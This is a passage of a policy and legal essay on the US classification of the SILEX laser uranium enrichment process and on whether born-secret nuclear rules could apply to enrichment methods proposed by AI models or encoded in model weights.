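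The document was seven pages long, three of which were biographies of the reviewers. Acton called a four-page analysis "insulting" and compared it with a nearly 200-page DOE assessment of another nuclear programme. He said he was not necessarily against SILEX and that a proper study might support it.

The history of the field supports the companies more than their short report does. The United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on its own laser programme before abandoning it in 1999, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. In 2011 Donald Kerr, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, said after a briefing that GE's process appeared "close to a real industrial process". SILEX did not complete its large pilot demonstration until 2025, although the weak market was partly responsible for the delay.

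But past failures are a poor guide to whether laser enrichment will spread once somebody makes it work. Marvin Miller, who had prepared classified studies of laser enrichment for the government in the 1980s, said in *Will lasers brighten nuclear's future?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2008) that the technology had posed no threat "because it hasn't worked before". He thought SILEX would be a concern if it worked.

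The companies' argument also weakens the case for secrecy. If difficulty is the greatest barrier to the spread of laser enrichment, classification has done less to prevent it than Goldsworthy suggested. But the effects of difficulty and secrecy are hard to separate, because a team with the designs and test results would find the work easier.

### Laser programmes in other countries

Governments were trying to enrich uranium with lasers long before SILEX existed. *Laser enrichment process called proliferation resistant* (Physics Today, 1979) reported that many technically advanced countries were working on it, but that outsiders struggled to learn the details because governments had classified some of the research and companies kept the rest confidential. The Christian Science Monitor counted 18 countries that had pursued laser enrichment, most of which had given up. It also cited a 2005 study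 by an American national laboratory that listed Brazil, China, Germany, India, Iran and Israel as reportedly still working on it.

Iraq and South Korea hid their laser enrichment programmes from international inspectors, according to The National Interest. In 2010 Robert Kelley, a former inspector, citing smuggled documents, alleged that Burma's military government was also pursuing laser enrichment, though it seems to have been far from succeeding.

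Iran's programme is the best known. In 2003 Iran admitted to inspectors that it had used lasers to enrich small quantities of uranium to about 3 per cent. The next year it admitted to having reached about 15 per cent, as Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, wrote in 2011 in Hudson Institute's *From Rags to Enriches*. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Lashkar Ab’ad*, named after the site, reports that inspectors thought the equipment could make small amounts of highly enriched uranium. The site never became fully operational because Iran could not buy essential equipment abroad. Iran dismantled the equipment in 2003, but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced in 2010 that the country had laser enrichment technology. In 2013 an American research group suspected that work at the site was continuing.

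In these cases, secrecy about other countries' designs did not stop governments from starting laser enrichment programmes. None of the cases is evidence that SILEX leaked. Many of the programmes were older than SILEX, and Iran's used other laser methods. Controls on equipment sales seem to have done more than controls on information to prevent Iran's programme from succeeding.

### What classification protects

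A government that wanted to copy SILEX would need to know that the process works, understand the principle behind it, and have the engineers and equipment to build a plant. Classification protects some of these better than others.

Classification hardly protects the knowledge that SILEX works, because Silex has to tell its shareholders about its progress and GLE needs customers, investors and a public licence. Ford called this kind of disclosure a "fact of" compromise, a term from intelligence work. Sometimes the most valuable thing an adversary can learn is that something is possible, because it can then spend money on the problem without fearing a dead end. Charles Ferguson, of the Council on Foreign Relations, made the same point to The Christian Science Monitor: "Once you've solved the problem, everyone knows it can be done." Julian Steyn, a nuclear fuel consultant, replied that having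 "a few extra dollars" would not be enough for another country to do it.

Ford agreed that the news would encourage research abroad, but he did not expect it to matter much to governments seeking weapons. They can tolerate a wasteful way of making bomb material. Before 1991 Iraq used an enrichment method so inefficient that inspectors had not thought to look for it. Sellers of reactor fuel are the most interested in cheap enrichment, and Ferguson expected France and Russia to pay particular attention. Ford's argument is persuasive about those two, which already had enrichment plants and nuclear weapons, but he conceded that a country building its first enrichment plant for peaceful reasons would be a problem.

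He was less convincing when he wrote that the "fact of" compromise had already happened. In 2011 the public evidence was a company's announcement that its process worked. GLE then obtained a licence but built nothing. A foreign official deciding in 2016 whether to fund laser research could reasonably have concluded that SILEX was not profitable.

The general principle of SILEX is public. Goldsworthy described it to the Australian Parliament, and a scientist at Los Alamos, a US government weapons laboratory, published a paper on SILEX. Aftergood described the paper's contents as unclassified in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. DOE presumes that enrichment theory is unclassified, so the paper does not look like a leak. It is evidence that officials never expected to keep the whole subject secret.

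Secrecy matters most for engineering information, such as designs, specifications and test results. Records of failures are also valuable, because they would help a competitor avoid the same failures. But documents cannot replace experienced staff, and Acton estimated that setting up enrichment on a meaningful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars, even for a government that had stolen information and components. Classification also does not stop anyone from buying lasers or other industrial equipment, which fall under export controls.

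Classification therefore mainly denies a shortcut to anyone copying the technology. That shortcut could save a competent team years but do little for a country that lacks the engineers to use it.

### The physicists' petition

In November 2010 Slakey petitioned the NRC on behalf of the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists. He asked the NRC to require every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence to assess the proliferation risks of its plant. (Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.) The society argued that the NRC reviewed security, accounting for material and other matters separately, but never together. An assessment would cover, for example, whether somebody could build such a plant without being detected.

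The NRC received comments on the petition from 2,389 people and organisations. Most sent identical emails supporting it, but the NRC also received 50 supporting letters, some from members of Congress, and two opposing letters. The NRC licensed GLE's Wilmington plant in September 2012, while the petition was still pending, and rejected the petition in 2013.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main reasons for not requiring companies to assess proliferation risk had little to do with classification. In *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), it argued that a company has no access to intelligence and so could not write a useful assessment. It also regarded foreign policy as the job of the President, Congress and the State Department, and its own security and inspection rules as adequate. The Congressional Research Service had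 advised in March 2012 that the commission had the legal authority to require an assessment, according to Seed Daily's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks Of Laser Enrichment Require Fuller NRC Review*.

The NRC relied on classification when it responded to concerns about the spread of the technology. Some supporters of the petition had warned that a licence or a working plant would increase foreign interest in lasers. *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013) records that the commissioners told their staff to add a reply assuring the public that the NRC's rules and other federal programmes protected the "classified design details" from potential proliferators.

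The supporters worried that other countries would learn that laser enrichment works. The NRC's reply, that those countries would not learn how SILEX is built, does not address this. Elsewhere the agency responded more directly, doubting that a licence would necessarily lead other countries to develop the technology, since they would also need money, expertise and political will. But it ruled that such effects were too speculative to consider in licensing, so it never had to estimate them.

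The agency relied even more on secrecy for enrichment processes developed in the United States. It cited the AEC's 1972 notice to inventors and was "confident" that the restrictions on Restricted Data adequately addressed the proliferation risks.

For SILEX, the NRC pointed to an assessment that the State Department prepared for the 1999 treaty. So the government had studied SILEX, but the NRC also stated that such assessments do not address domestic licensing, and they concentrate on whether the partner country will protect what it receives. Acton wanted to know how a commercial plant in America would affect other governments, and he complained that officials "did not even try" to find out.

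The agency's claim that GLE's plant would be easy to detect, because the site would cover nearly 100 acres, was also irrelevant. A government making a few bombs would not build a plant that large. Acton had already observed that Pakistan's centrifuge plant, which produced material for its weapons, was less than a hundredth of the size of today's commercial plants.

The commissioners ordered staff to review the rules periodically to make sure they were adequate for enrichment technologies the agency had not licensed before.

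### Secrecy can get in the way of inspectors

If other countries build laser plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) will need to recognise and inspect them. The agency checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to The National Interest, the IAEA described its experience as "very limited" because no declared laser plant was operating under its supervision. In 2013 the United States excluded GLE's laser testing from the list of sites it offered for inspection. NRC staff were working with DOE to find out whether the IAEA could carry out meaningful inspections without learning classified information.

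GLE said in 2010 that laser plants would give off detectable signs, but it did not identify them. It had good reason to withhold them, since a list would help anyone trying to hide a plant. But outside scientists could not test the claim, and critics had no reason to accept it untested. Classification may have made SILEX harder to copy, but it may also have left inspectors less prepared for copies.

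The Nuclear Threat Initiative published *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* as GLE prepared its Kentucky plant. Its analysts think the technology would "certainly lower the barrier" for a determined government, though they accept that a secret laser programme would still be difficult. They recommend tighter export controls on specialised lasers and wider reporting to the IAEA, neither of which depends on keeping the process secret.

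### Two imperfect comparisons

Centrifuge technology spread even though governments had classified it. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology taken illicitly from Urenco, and Acton thinks Brazil and India may too. The leak began when Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked on centrifuges in the Netherlands, took the technology to Pakistan. Acton doubted that anyone could prevent such a leak from SILEX "over the decades" that a plant would operate. He and Kemp predicted a leak but did not report one, though a successful theft might stay hidden for years.

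One commenter on the petition objected that American intelligence knew what Khan was doing and that politics, not a lack of security, let him continue. That may be right, but the secrets had already gotten out, so the objection does little to support relying on classification.

Even so, by Acton's count only 14 countries operated enrichment plants when he wrote, some seventy years after the first. Kemp attributes little of this restraint to secrecy. As Jenkins summarises his work, the information needed to build simple centrifuges has long been public and many countries could build them, so governments that want to limit proliferation should pay more attention to why states want weapons. Kemp's argument also suggests that lasers have not spread partly because a government that wants bomb material can use centrifuges, which are already proven, and has little need to take a risk on SILEX.

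CRISLA, the laser enrichment process that LIS Technologies is trying to revive, is described in a public patent, but no country appears to have built a plant from it. This suggests that publication alone does not cause a laser process to spread. However, CRISLA had failed commercially, and a patent contains far less than the full designs of a working plant, so this case cannot show what would have happened if Silex had published everything.

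Until recently there was also little reason to copy SILEX. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, predicted that several advanced countries would intensify their research once a pilot plant had shown that laser enrichment worked. It expected some of them to develop the technology five to ten years after an American demonstration. GLE completed its large-scale demonstration in 2025, so on that forecast the first foreign laser plants would appear between 2030 and 2035.

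## Would the power to classify a private invention survive in court?

No court has decided whether the classification of SILEX was constitutional, because Silex and USEC accepted it in 2001 and nobody else challenged it. Secrecy News noted at the time that courts had never tested the laws that let the government control private information. The closest case, over a magazine article in 1979, ended before an appeals court could rule.

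The companies' consent also left other critics without a case. American courts recognise a right to receive information, but the Supreme Court has described it as a right of willing speakers and willing listeners (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). Silex guarded its designs as trade secrets, so a physicist who wanted to read them had no willing speaker.

Silex would have been an awkward plaintiff even if it had objected. It was a foreign company whose scientists worked in Sydney, and Mark and Scher think American free-speech rights belong only to speakers within American jurisdiction. USEC, an American company, would have had a stronger claim.

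### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He had pieced the explanation together from interviews and public sources. The magazine's managing editor sent DOE a copy and asked it to check the technical details. DOE's reviewers concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data, and officials offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

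The government relied on two sections of the Atomic Energy Act. One makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give an advantage to any foreign nation. It applies to people who obtained the data lawfully as well as to those who stole it. The other section lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation before it happens.

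The magazine argued that anyone diligent could find the same information. The government conceded that some of it was public, but said the danger lay in explaining several concepts together for the first time in print. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped build the wartime bomb, testified in writing for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) ruled for the government. Judge Warren thought the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide because a country would still need advanced industry and skilled scientists. To show how long a simple idea can elude experts, he cited French physicists who overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction in the late 1930s, a mistake no other nuclear physicist noticed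 for about a year. He also noted that only five countries had built a hydrogen bomb in the 26 years since the first American test, which he took as a sign that the information was harder to find than the magazine claimed.

Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but that people could correct that error later, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He called this the "disparity of risk". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

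This argument is powerful, but a judge could use it to suppress almost anything about nuclear weapons, however small the chance of harm, because the imagined harm is so large. Warren formally found that publication "will result in" immediate damage to the United States. But his more specific findings were only that the article "could" help some countries build a weapon sooner, and he did not estimate how likely this was.

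Warren also made the "reason to believe" requirement easy to satisfy. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, had said he was convinced that publication would benefit the country. Zhang and Henderson observe in *AI “Born Secret”?* that once Warren had found the data dangerous, he seems to have assumed the defendants had reason to believe it was. On that reading, an honest belief that publication would do good is not a defence.

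Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the magazine to recognise the harm the article could do and had asked the court to give the parties a last chance to settle. Warren offered them a panel of mediators made up of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The parties did not agree, and he barred the magazine from publishing the restricted parts of the article.

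He expected the case to reach the Supreme Court. But while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing the information the government wanted to suppress. The government gave up the case, and on 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ended it with a one-word entry, "dismissed" (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). Morland's article appeared in November.

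Other courts may find Warren's opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Warren was also ruling on a preliminary injunction, for which the government only had to show that it was reasonably likely to win. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, therefore overstates the opinion's weight in writing that it still provides precedent for later decisions about classification.

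### The free-speech objection

American courts distrust prior restraints, orders that stop publication in advance, more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the government has suppressed. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an injunction against a newspaper but said the government could stop a newspaper from printing the location of troops in wartime.

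The leading modern case concerned the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing them. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice William Brennan added that judges could not restrain the press based on "surmise or conjecture".

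Born classification fits badly with this standard because it depends on the subject of the information rather than on proof of danger. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, told a House subcommittee that it was "constitutionally unacceptable" for the government to suppress material just because it belonged to a restricted category.

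The government's best reply in 1979 was that Congress had already judged the danger of disclosure and that judges should defer to that judgement. No statute had authorised the injunction against the Pentagon Papers, which was part of the reason Justice Byron White voted against it. In *Progressive*, the government had the Atomic Energy Act, which defined the information, made its disclosure a crime and allowed injunctions. Warren agreed that the statute was the most important difference between the cases, though he also thought the Pentagon Papers were mostly historical.

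But White had asked for "express and appropriately limited" authorisation. The definition of Restricted Data is express, but it covers "all data concerning" the production of enriched uranium, which is hard to call limited. Warren rejected the argument that the statute was too broad, but only "as applied to this case", which was about the design of the hydrogen bomb. A judge could accept his ruling and still find the same words too broad when applied to a laboratory's notes on reactor fuel.

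DOE's later rules would help the government because officials now have to weigh the harm of publication, so they could show a judge more than what the information is about. The rules also require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide, which resembles a safeguard Justice John Harlan proposed in his Pentagon Papers dissent. He thought courts should check that the head of the department had personally considered the matter, then let the executive judge the harm. But Harlan was in the minority, and a court today would probably want to examine the danger itself.

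The government could also cite a more recent precedent, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving "material support" to designated terrorist groups, even though the plaintiffs wanted to teach them peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. Mark and Scher note that the government did not have to prove an imminent attack. But that law covered help to named groups, whereas an article is available to everyone, including the voters who are supposed to judge the government's nuclear policy.

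### The property objection

A company could also argue that the government had taken its invention without paying for it. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. Classification can lower the value of a process because the owner cannot freely choose partners, buyers or the countries to work in.

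The government could reply that the owner still has the process and can earn money from it. GLE's licence and Silex's right to royalties are good evidence for this. The government could also cite another holding in *Monsanto*, that a company has no claim if it hands over data in return for a government benefit, knowing what officials may do with them. This argument would be strong against Silex, which accepted the secrecy rules to enter the American market.

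Third, the government could reply that inventors in this field never had a right to disclose their work and so have lost nothing, because the definition of Restricted Data is older than any modern enrichment process. This reply is more troubling because, if courts accepted it, Congress could avoid paying compensation by declaring a whole subject secret before anyone had invented anything in it.

Inventors under patent secrecy orders have a statutory right to compensation, but the House committee called it "more illusory than real". It heard that inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, while the military's patent board had requested tens of thousands of orders. The department had denied ten of the claims and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor had sued.

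Defence agencies argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government chose not to buy. That argument would be weak against an enrichment company, which would sell to private power companies at well-known prices. But its losses would still be hard to prove before it had a working plant. Even if a court found a taking, it would only order the government to pay and would leave the secrecy in place.

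### Is know-how easier to restrict than an article?

The government would find it easier to restrict SILEX than Morland's article, mainly because a company's technical know-how is used to build things. Mark and Scher describe several cases in which judges upheld rules on software because the government was regulating what the software did. In 2008, for example, a federal court in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer for illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, although he argued that code was speech. Sending SILEX drawings to a foreign manufacturer would be more like that export than journalism.

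Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect research less in a commercial setting than in a university. They may be right, but the usual reason for giving commercial speech less protection is that it advertises something for sale. A technical report is not an advertisement just because a company wrote it. If a Silex scientist had wanted to publish a paper in a physics journal, the company's ownership of the results should not have mattered much.

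The company's own interest in secrecy matters more. Silex would have kept its designs confidential under any law, and few people outside the company could claim to need them. Morland, by contrast, wanted to publish his article to show that official secrecy did not protect the country, and he thought the technical details were the proof. Warren dismissed this too quickly, because it is hard to convince readers that a secret is easy to discover without showing them that somebody has discovered it.

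In one respect, the government had an easier case against the article than it would have with SILEX. The article described a hydrogen bomb, so Warren could plausibly link it to mass death. A new way to enrich uranium is dangerous only if some government obtains it, spends heavily, solves the engineering problems and then decides to make weapons with it, and experts disagree about whether SILEX would make this much easier. The government might well lose on SILEX if a court demanded proof of direct and immediate damage.

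But the government would rarely need to meet that standard against a company, because it licenses enrichment plants, controls exports and grants the clearances that staff need. These powers let it set conditions on a company without asking a judge to block disclosure, but they give it no similar control over a magazine.

### What reviewers told DOE in the 1990s

DOE limited who could classify private information, but this only partly addressed the complaints of public interest groups, because the groups objected to the power itself.

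The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended "high fences around narrow areas" in *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995). The review noted that the Atomic Energy Act allowed DOE to close off an entire area of science and engineering. The Council wanted DOE to classify less and to justify what it did classify, but it did not call this power unconstitutional.

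The National Research Council recommended that those who wanted secrecy bear the burden of proof, and that DOE classify a subject only if the benefits clearly outweighed the disadvantages. DOE adopted much of this in the criteria that officials still use. The council also wanted DOE to make its rules through public notice and comment, partly because courts can review rules made that way, and DOE did so in 1997.

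More important for a future lawsuit, the reviewers also wanted an independent group to consider legislation that would give people "meaningful judicial review" of Restricted Data, as they already had for national security information. When someone sues for national security information under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can review whether officials classified it properly. Restricted Data falls under a separate exemption for information that another statute keeps secret, which leaves the judge less to examine, and DOE could not change that by regulation.

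The reviewers focused mainly on the government's own files, which DOE estimated at 280 million classified pages. Their advice on the burden of proof is even more persuasive for private work, because the government cannot claim that it paid for the research or that the researcher promised secrecy.

### Could Congress do the same for AI research?

Mark and Scher ask whether the government could classify dangerous AI research as it does nuclear research. They support the idea in principle, but expect it to face serious legal trouble. Enforcing it by stopping a researcher from publishing would be a "classic prior restraint", and the government would have to meet Stewart's standard. In 1979 it could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining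 speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

They also conclude that no agency has the authority to classify AI research. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to grant that authority, and the Atomic Energy Act is the obvious model.

Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading, although they can still find that reading persuasive if it is careful and consistent. DOE could argue that it and the AEC have read the Atomic Energy Act to cover private information for decades. An opponent could answer that the Justice Department had doubts in 1947 and again in 1965, and that Congress never added the words that Attorney General Clark suggested. The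 Act's broad definition of Restricted Data still favours DOE.

Mark and Scher also list the conditions that courts impose on systems requiring official permission to speak. The rules must have clear standards, officials must decide promptly, a court must be able to review the decision, and the government must justify a refusal. DOE's prepublication review of potential Restricted Data looks much like such a system. It has published standards, but the Secretary has no deadline for deciding on private information, and DOE hears the appeals itself. A lawsuit over these procedures might have a better chance than an attack on the idea of born-classified information. Congress would be wise not to copy the procedures for AI.

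### Against whom would the power hold?

The power is practically secure when the firm consents, because there is nobody to bring a case. A firm that accepted secrecy in return for access to the market would also find it hard to demand compensation later.

An unwilling firm would have a serious case but would probably lose most of it. A court is likely to accept that Congress can stop a company from passing detailed enrichment designs to foreigners or selling them to any buyer. The firm could do better with narrower arguments, such as that particular data are harmless or that DOE has taken too long to decide. It might also win compensation. Few firms would get as far as a judgment, though, because a company that wants to build an enrichment plant in the United States needs the government's goodwill for years. The most likely challenger is a small company or a university scientist who has no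 plant to build and wants to publish.

A publisher is in the strongest position. The government could probably still obtain a temporary order blocking publication of a detailed and accurate weapon design, and perhaps of complete plans for an enrichment plant. It would be much less likely to succeed against a general account of SILEX, or an article that assembled published facts about laser enrichment, because it would struggle to show immediate harm. It would also have to act before anybody else published. The injunction against *The Progressive* lasted about six months and became pointless once another newspaper printed the information. After that the government could only prosecute, and Mark and Scher point out that a trial may force it to reveal more secrets.

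## Would the same rules work if an AI system proposed a new enrichment process?

The rules would work fairly well if a U.S. company found the process with a commercial AI model, understood what it had and told DOE. They would work badly if somebody abroad found it with a model on their own computer, or if software published it before anyone had read it. The statutory definition of Restricted Data would probably cover the information in every case, but SILEX's classification went smoothly because of circumstances that the law does not guarantee.

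When DOE classified the SILEX information in 2001, its Federal Register notice named one inventor, Silex, and one company with rights to the process, USEC, so officials knew whom to inspect and whose commercial interests they had to protect. Both companies accepted secrecy because they needed government permission to go further with the process. Few copies of the sensitive details existed outside the two companies, and Silex worked inside a guarded research site.

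Development was also slow. By DOE's dating, Silex had worked on the process for nine years before the Secretary classified it, and USEC had held the rights to it for five. Twenty months passed between the signing of the treaty and the announcement. The delay did little harm, because nobody was close to building a plant. The other government involved was an ally with its own law on nuclear know-how and inspectors to enforce it.

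The rules also depend on inventors knowing that governments will take an interest in their work. Goldsworthy and Struve knew this because they set out to enrich uranium, but somebody who asks an AI system about isotopes for hospitals might not.

### Has this happened yet?

As of early December 2026, no enrichment process proposed by an AI system is publicly known. The laser processes in the news, SILEX and CRISLA, are human inventions from the last century. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such proposal exists, because a company that had one would want to protect a trade secret, and if the Secretary classified it, DOE's public notice would not have to mention AI.

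Events in biology suggest that the question could arise soon. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that about 950 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

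A dispute over who had found it first followed within weeks. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

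In biology the dispute is mainly about credit. If the finding had been a uranium enrichment process, the answer would also have affected which rules applied. DOE would have needed to know whether the information came from Denmark or the United States, whether anyone had produced it under a government contract, and whether there had been one discovery or two. The people involved could not agree on this even though both groups came forward.

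The comparison is limited because the agents searched existing data, whereas a new enrichment process would have to work in a machine that nobody has built.

### Could an answer or a model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI systems. In the *Progressive* case, the government treated an explanation pieced together from public sources as secret. Zhang and Henderson reason that a model's answer could also be secret, so its developer could be liable. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the NRC could subpoena a developer to examine suspicious outputs.

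They then extend the argument to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, they suggest, the model may be "born secret" from the moment training encoded the information, or perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would be. If the developer can prevent the model from disclosing it, only the outputs might be secret. Developers can filter the answers of a closed model, which customers use over the internet, but they cannot rely on filters for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and remove them.

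In the last step of their argument, which concerns intent, Zhang and Henderson think a developer's own safety warnings might help the government prove that the developer had "reason to believe" a disclosure would injure the United States. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to the nuclear and other risks it had predicted a year earlier.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because a general warning that future models may be dangerous is poor evidence that a company had reason to believe one particular answer would harm the country. If courts accepted the inference, developers would also have a reason to stop publishing warnings, which would leave the government worse informed.

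The argument about outputs is stronger. Zhang and Henderson focus mainly on weapon designs, but the definition of Restricted Data also covers enrichment and does not mention an author. The argument is harder to reconcile with DOE's rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify private information, and must do so in writing. Neither official could review everything a popular model writes in a day.

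Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines information as facts, data or knowledge "as opposed to the medium in which it is contained". The Secretary therefore classifies a fact, and one decision could cover every answer, file and printout that reveals it. If a model reproduced an element of SILEX that DOE classified in 2001, the Secretary might not need to make a new decision, since officials could apply the existing guide. But DOE limits classification guides to people who need them, so neither the user nor the developer could check the model's answer against one.

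The signature rule is an obstacle when the process is new, because the Secretary cannot sign a determination about something that nobody in government has seen. Until the Secretary signs one, the AI system's answer is at most presumptively classified, and it is unclear how far that presumption binds a private person. Zhang and Henderson may be right that an answer could be born secret, but DOE's regulation makes it hard to say that anyone has classified it.

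Part 1045 gives their argument some support in the case of weights. It defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, and weights are in electronic form. If a model had memorised a secret document from its training data and could recite it, officials could reasonably treat the weights as a copy of the document.

A process that no one has thought of yet is different, because the model might work it out in response to a series of questions, as a physicist might, without having stored it. If being able to derive a secret counted as containing it, every sufficiently capable model would be classified matter, even if no one had asked it about uranium. The Secretary could not describe the information in such a determination, because it would not exist yet. Classifying only some of the weights would also be difficult, because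 a model's knowledge of one subject is usually spread over many parameters that the model uses for other subjects too.

DOE could also use its prepublication review of potential Restricted Data, which does not need the Secretary's signature. Read broadly, the review requirement would oblige a developer to submit a model before publishing its weights. But "potential" is a vague threshold for a system that can discuss almost any subject, and DOE's reviewers would have to question the model at length because they could not read it like a report. The regulation also has little force against private developers. Except for violations that cause information to be misclassified, it provides only for administrative sanctions, such as reprimand, suspension and termination. The Act's criminal penalties for disclosure would still apply, but the government would have to prove that the developer intended,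 or had reason to believe, that the disclosure would harm the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

The First Amendment may make weights easier to restrict than outputs. Mark and Scher think it probably protects text that people create with a language model, but not the weights. They cite *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing his encryption program. By their account, the appeals court declined to treat object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as speech because it gives instructions to a computer rather than to people. The case is not binding precedent, and courts have not settled the question for AI. The government would find it easier, though, to describe the secret in an output than in the weights.

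The signature rule could also disappear if DOE adopts its pending proposal on expiry dates and then lets Part 1045 lapse. That would remove one obstacle to the argument that AI outputs are born secret.

### A start-up with a commercial model

Suppose a start-up in Texas wants to produce isotopes for hospitals. Its engineers use a closed model that runs on the developer's computers. After weeks of questions, the model outlines a new separation method, and the engineers realise it should work on uranium.

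Part 1045 applies to any "person" who generates potential Restricted Data, and it defines persons as individuals, companies, governments and any "other entity". It makes more sense to treat an AI model as a tool and the start-up as the generator. An official could try to classify the model as an "other entity", but this would achieve nothing because a model cannot apply for a clearance or go to prison. The model's developer might also count as a generator, because its computers produced the text.

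The engineers now have 180 days to report the method under the Atomic Energy Act, unless they apply for a patent first. They could argue that the duty applies only to a person who "makes" an invention, and that they did not make this one. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law, so the method might have no inventor if the engineers contributed very little. A court would probably reject this argument, because the 180 days start when a person "first discovers or first has reason to believe" that the invention is useful for producing special nuclear material, which can happen when someone reads an AI system's answer.

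The engineers have some reason to report, because DOE must keep such reports in confidence and cannot normally share them without the owner's authority. But they have 180 days to do so, and in that time they may put the idea into further conversations with the model, store it on a commercial cloud service and describe it to investors. The AEC's 1972 notice, which Secrecy News described, would not lead them to report sooner, since the AEC asked researchers to report only after they had demonstrated a process.

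The AI system's developer probably has a copy of the answer in its logs, but its staff may never have read it, so they may not know they have a secret to protect or report.

Once DOE hears about the method, the Secretary could sign much the same determination as in 2001. DOE would be dealing with a known company that wants to do business in the United States, and the determination would also cover the developer's copies. Officials would have to find those copies, including backups, without showing the answer to many more people. If the developer trained later models on customers' conversations, deleting the logs might not be enough, because the method could have entered the new weights. In the CRISPR dispute, Anthropic gave an assurance that it does not train Claude on user transcripts, and DOE would want the same assurance from every company that had handled the answer.

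The government has other ways to pressure a developer. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, in 2026 it used export-control law to take one of Anthropic's commercial models offline over a claim that somebody could bypass its safeguards. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science* (2026) reports that Anthropic had restored access to its affected models by 3 July.

The rules could therefore handle the start-up, though less neatly than they handled Silex. DOE would have to deal with an extra company that never wanted the secret, and might hear about the method only after it had been copied for months.

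### A student with a downloaded model

Now suppose a physics student downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a university computer, in a country that has no agreement with the United States like the one for SILEX. The student questions the model and gets a similar answer.

The student generated the information abroad. Part 1045 leaves it unclear whether the Secretary can classify private work done in other countries, but the Secretary could claim that power. If an American company had trained the model, officials might also argue, following Zhang and Henderson, that the information was first generated in the United States, during training. That argument would be weak if the model had worked out the method only in response to the student's questions.

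No provider has logs, and no supplier could notice unusual requests. The student might recognise the method's importance or put it in a thesis chapter about something else. The American duty to report applies to "any person", but a court probably would not apply it to a foreign student who had never dealt with the United States. Whether anyone has to report the method would depend on local law, and many countries may have no law that covers an untested idea.

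The Secretary's signature could help the government act against an American website that copied the thesis, or an American company that wanted to develop the method. It would not affect the student's computer or anyone else's copy of the model. Zhang and Henderson likewise point out that nobody can take back weights that contain secrets once they are released.

Publishing a notice might do more harm than good. It would show foreign governments that American experts took the method seriously, and anyone who had seen the thesis could guess which method the notice meant. If only a few people had noticed the thesis, DOE might be wiser to say nothing publicly and ask the student's government for help. That could work with a friendly country, as it did with Australia. But the SILEX Agreement identified the company by its registration number, and diplomats cannot write such a treaty until they know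 who has the information.

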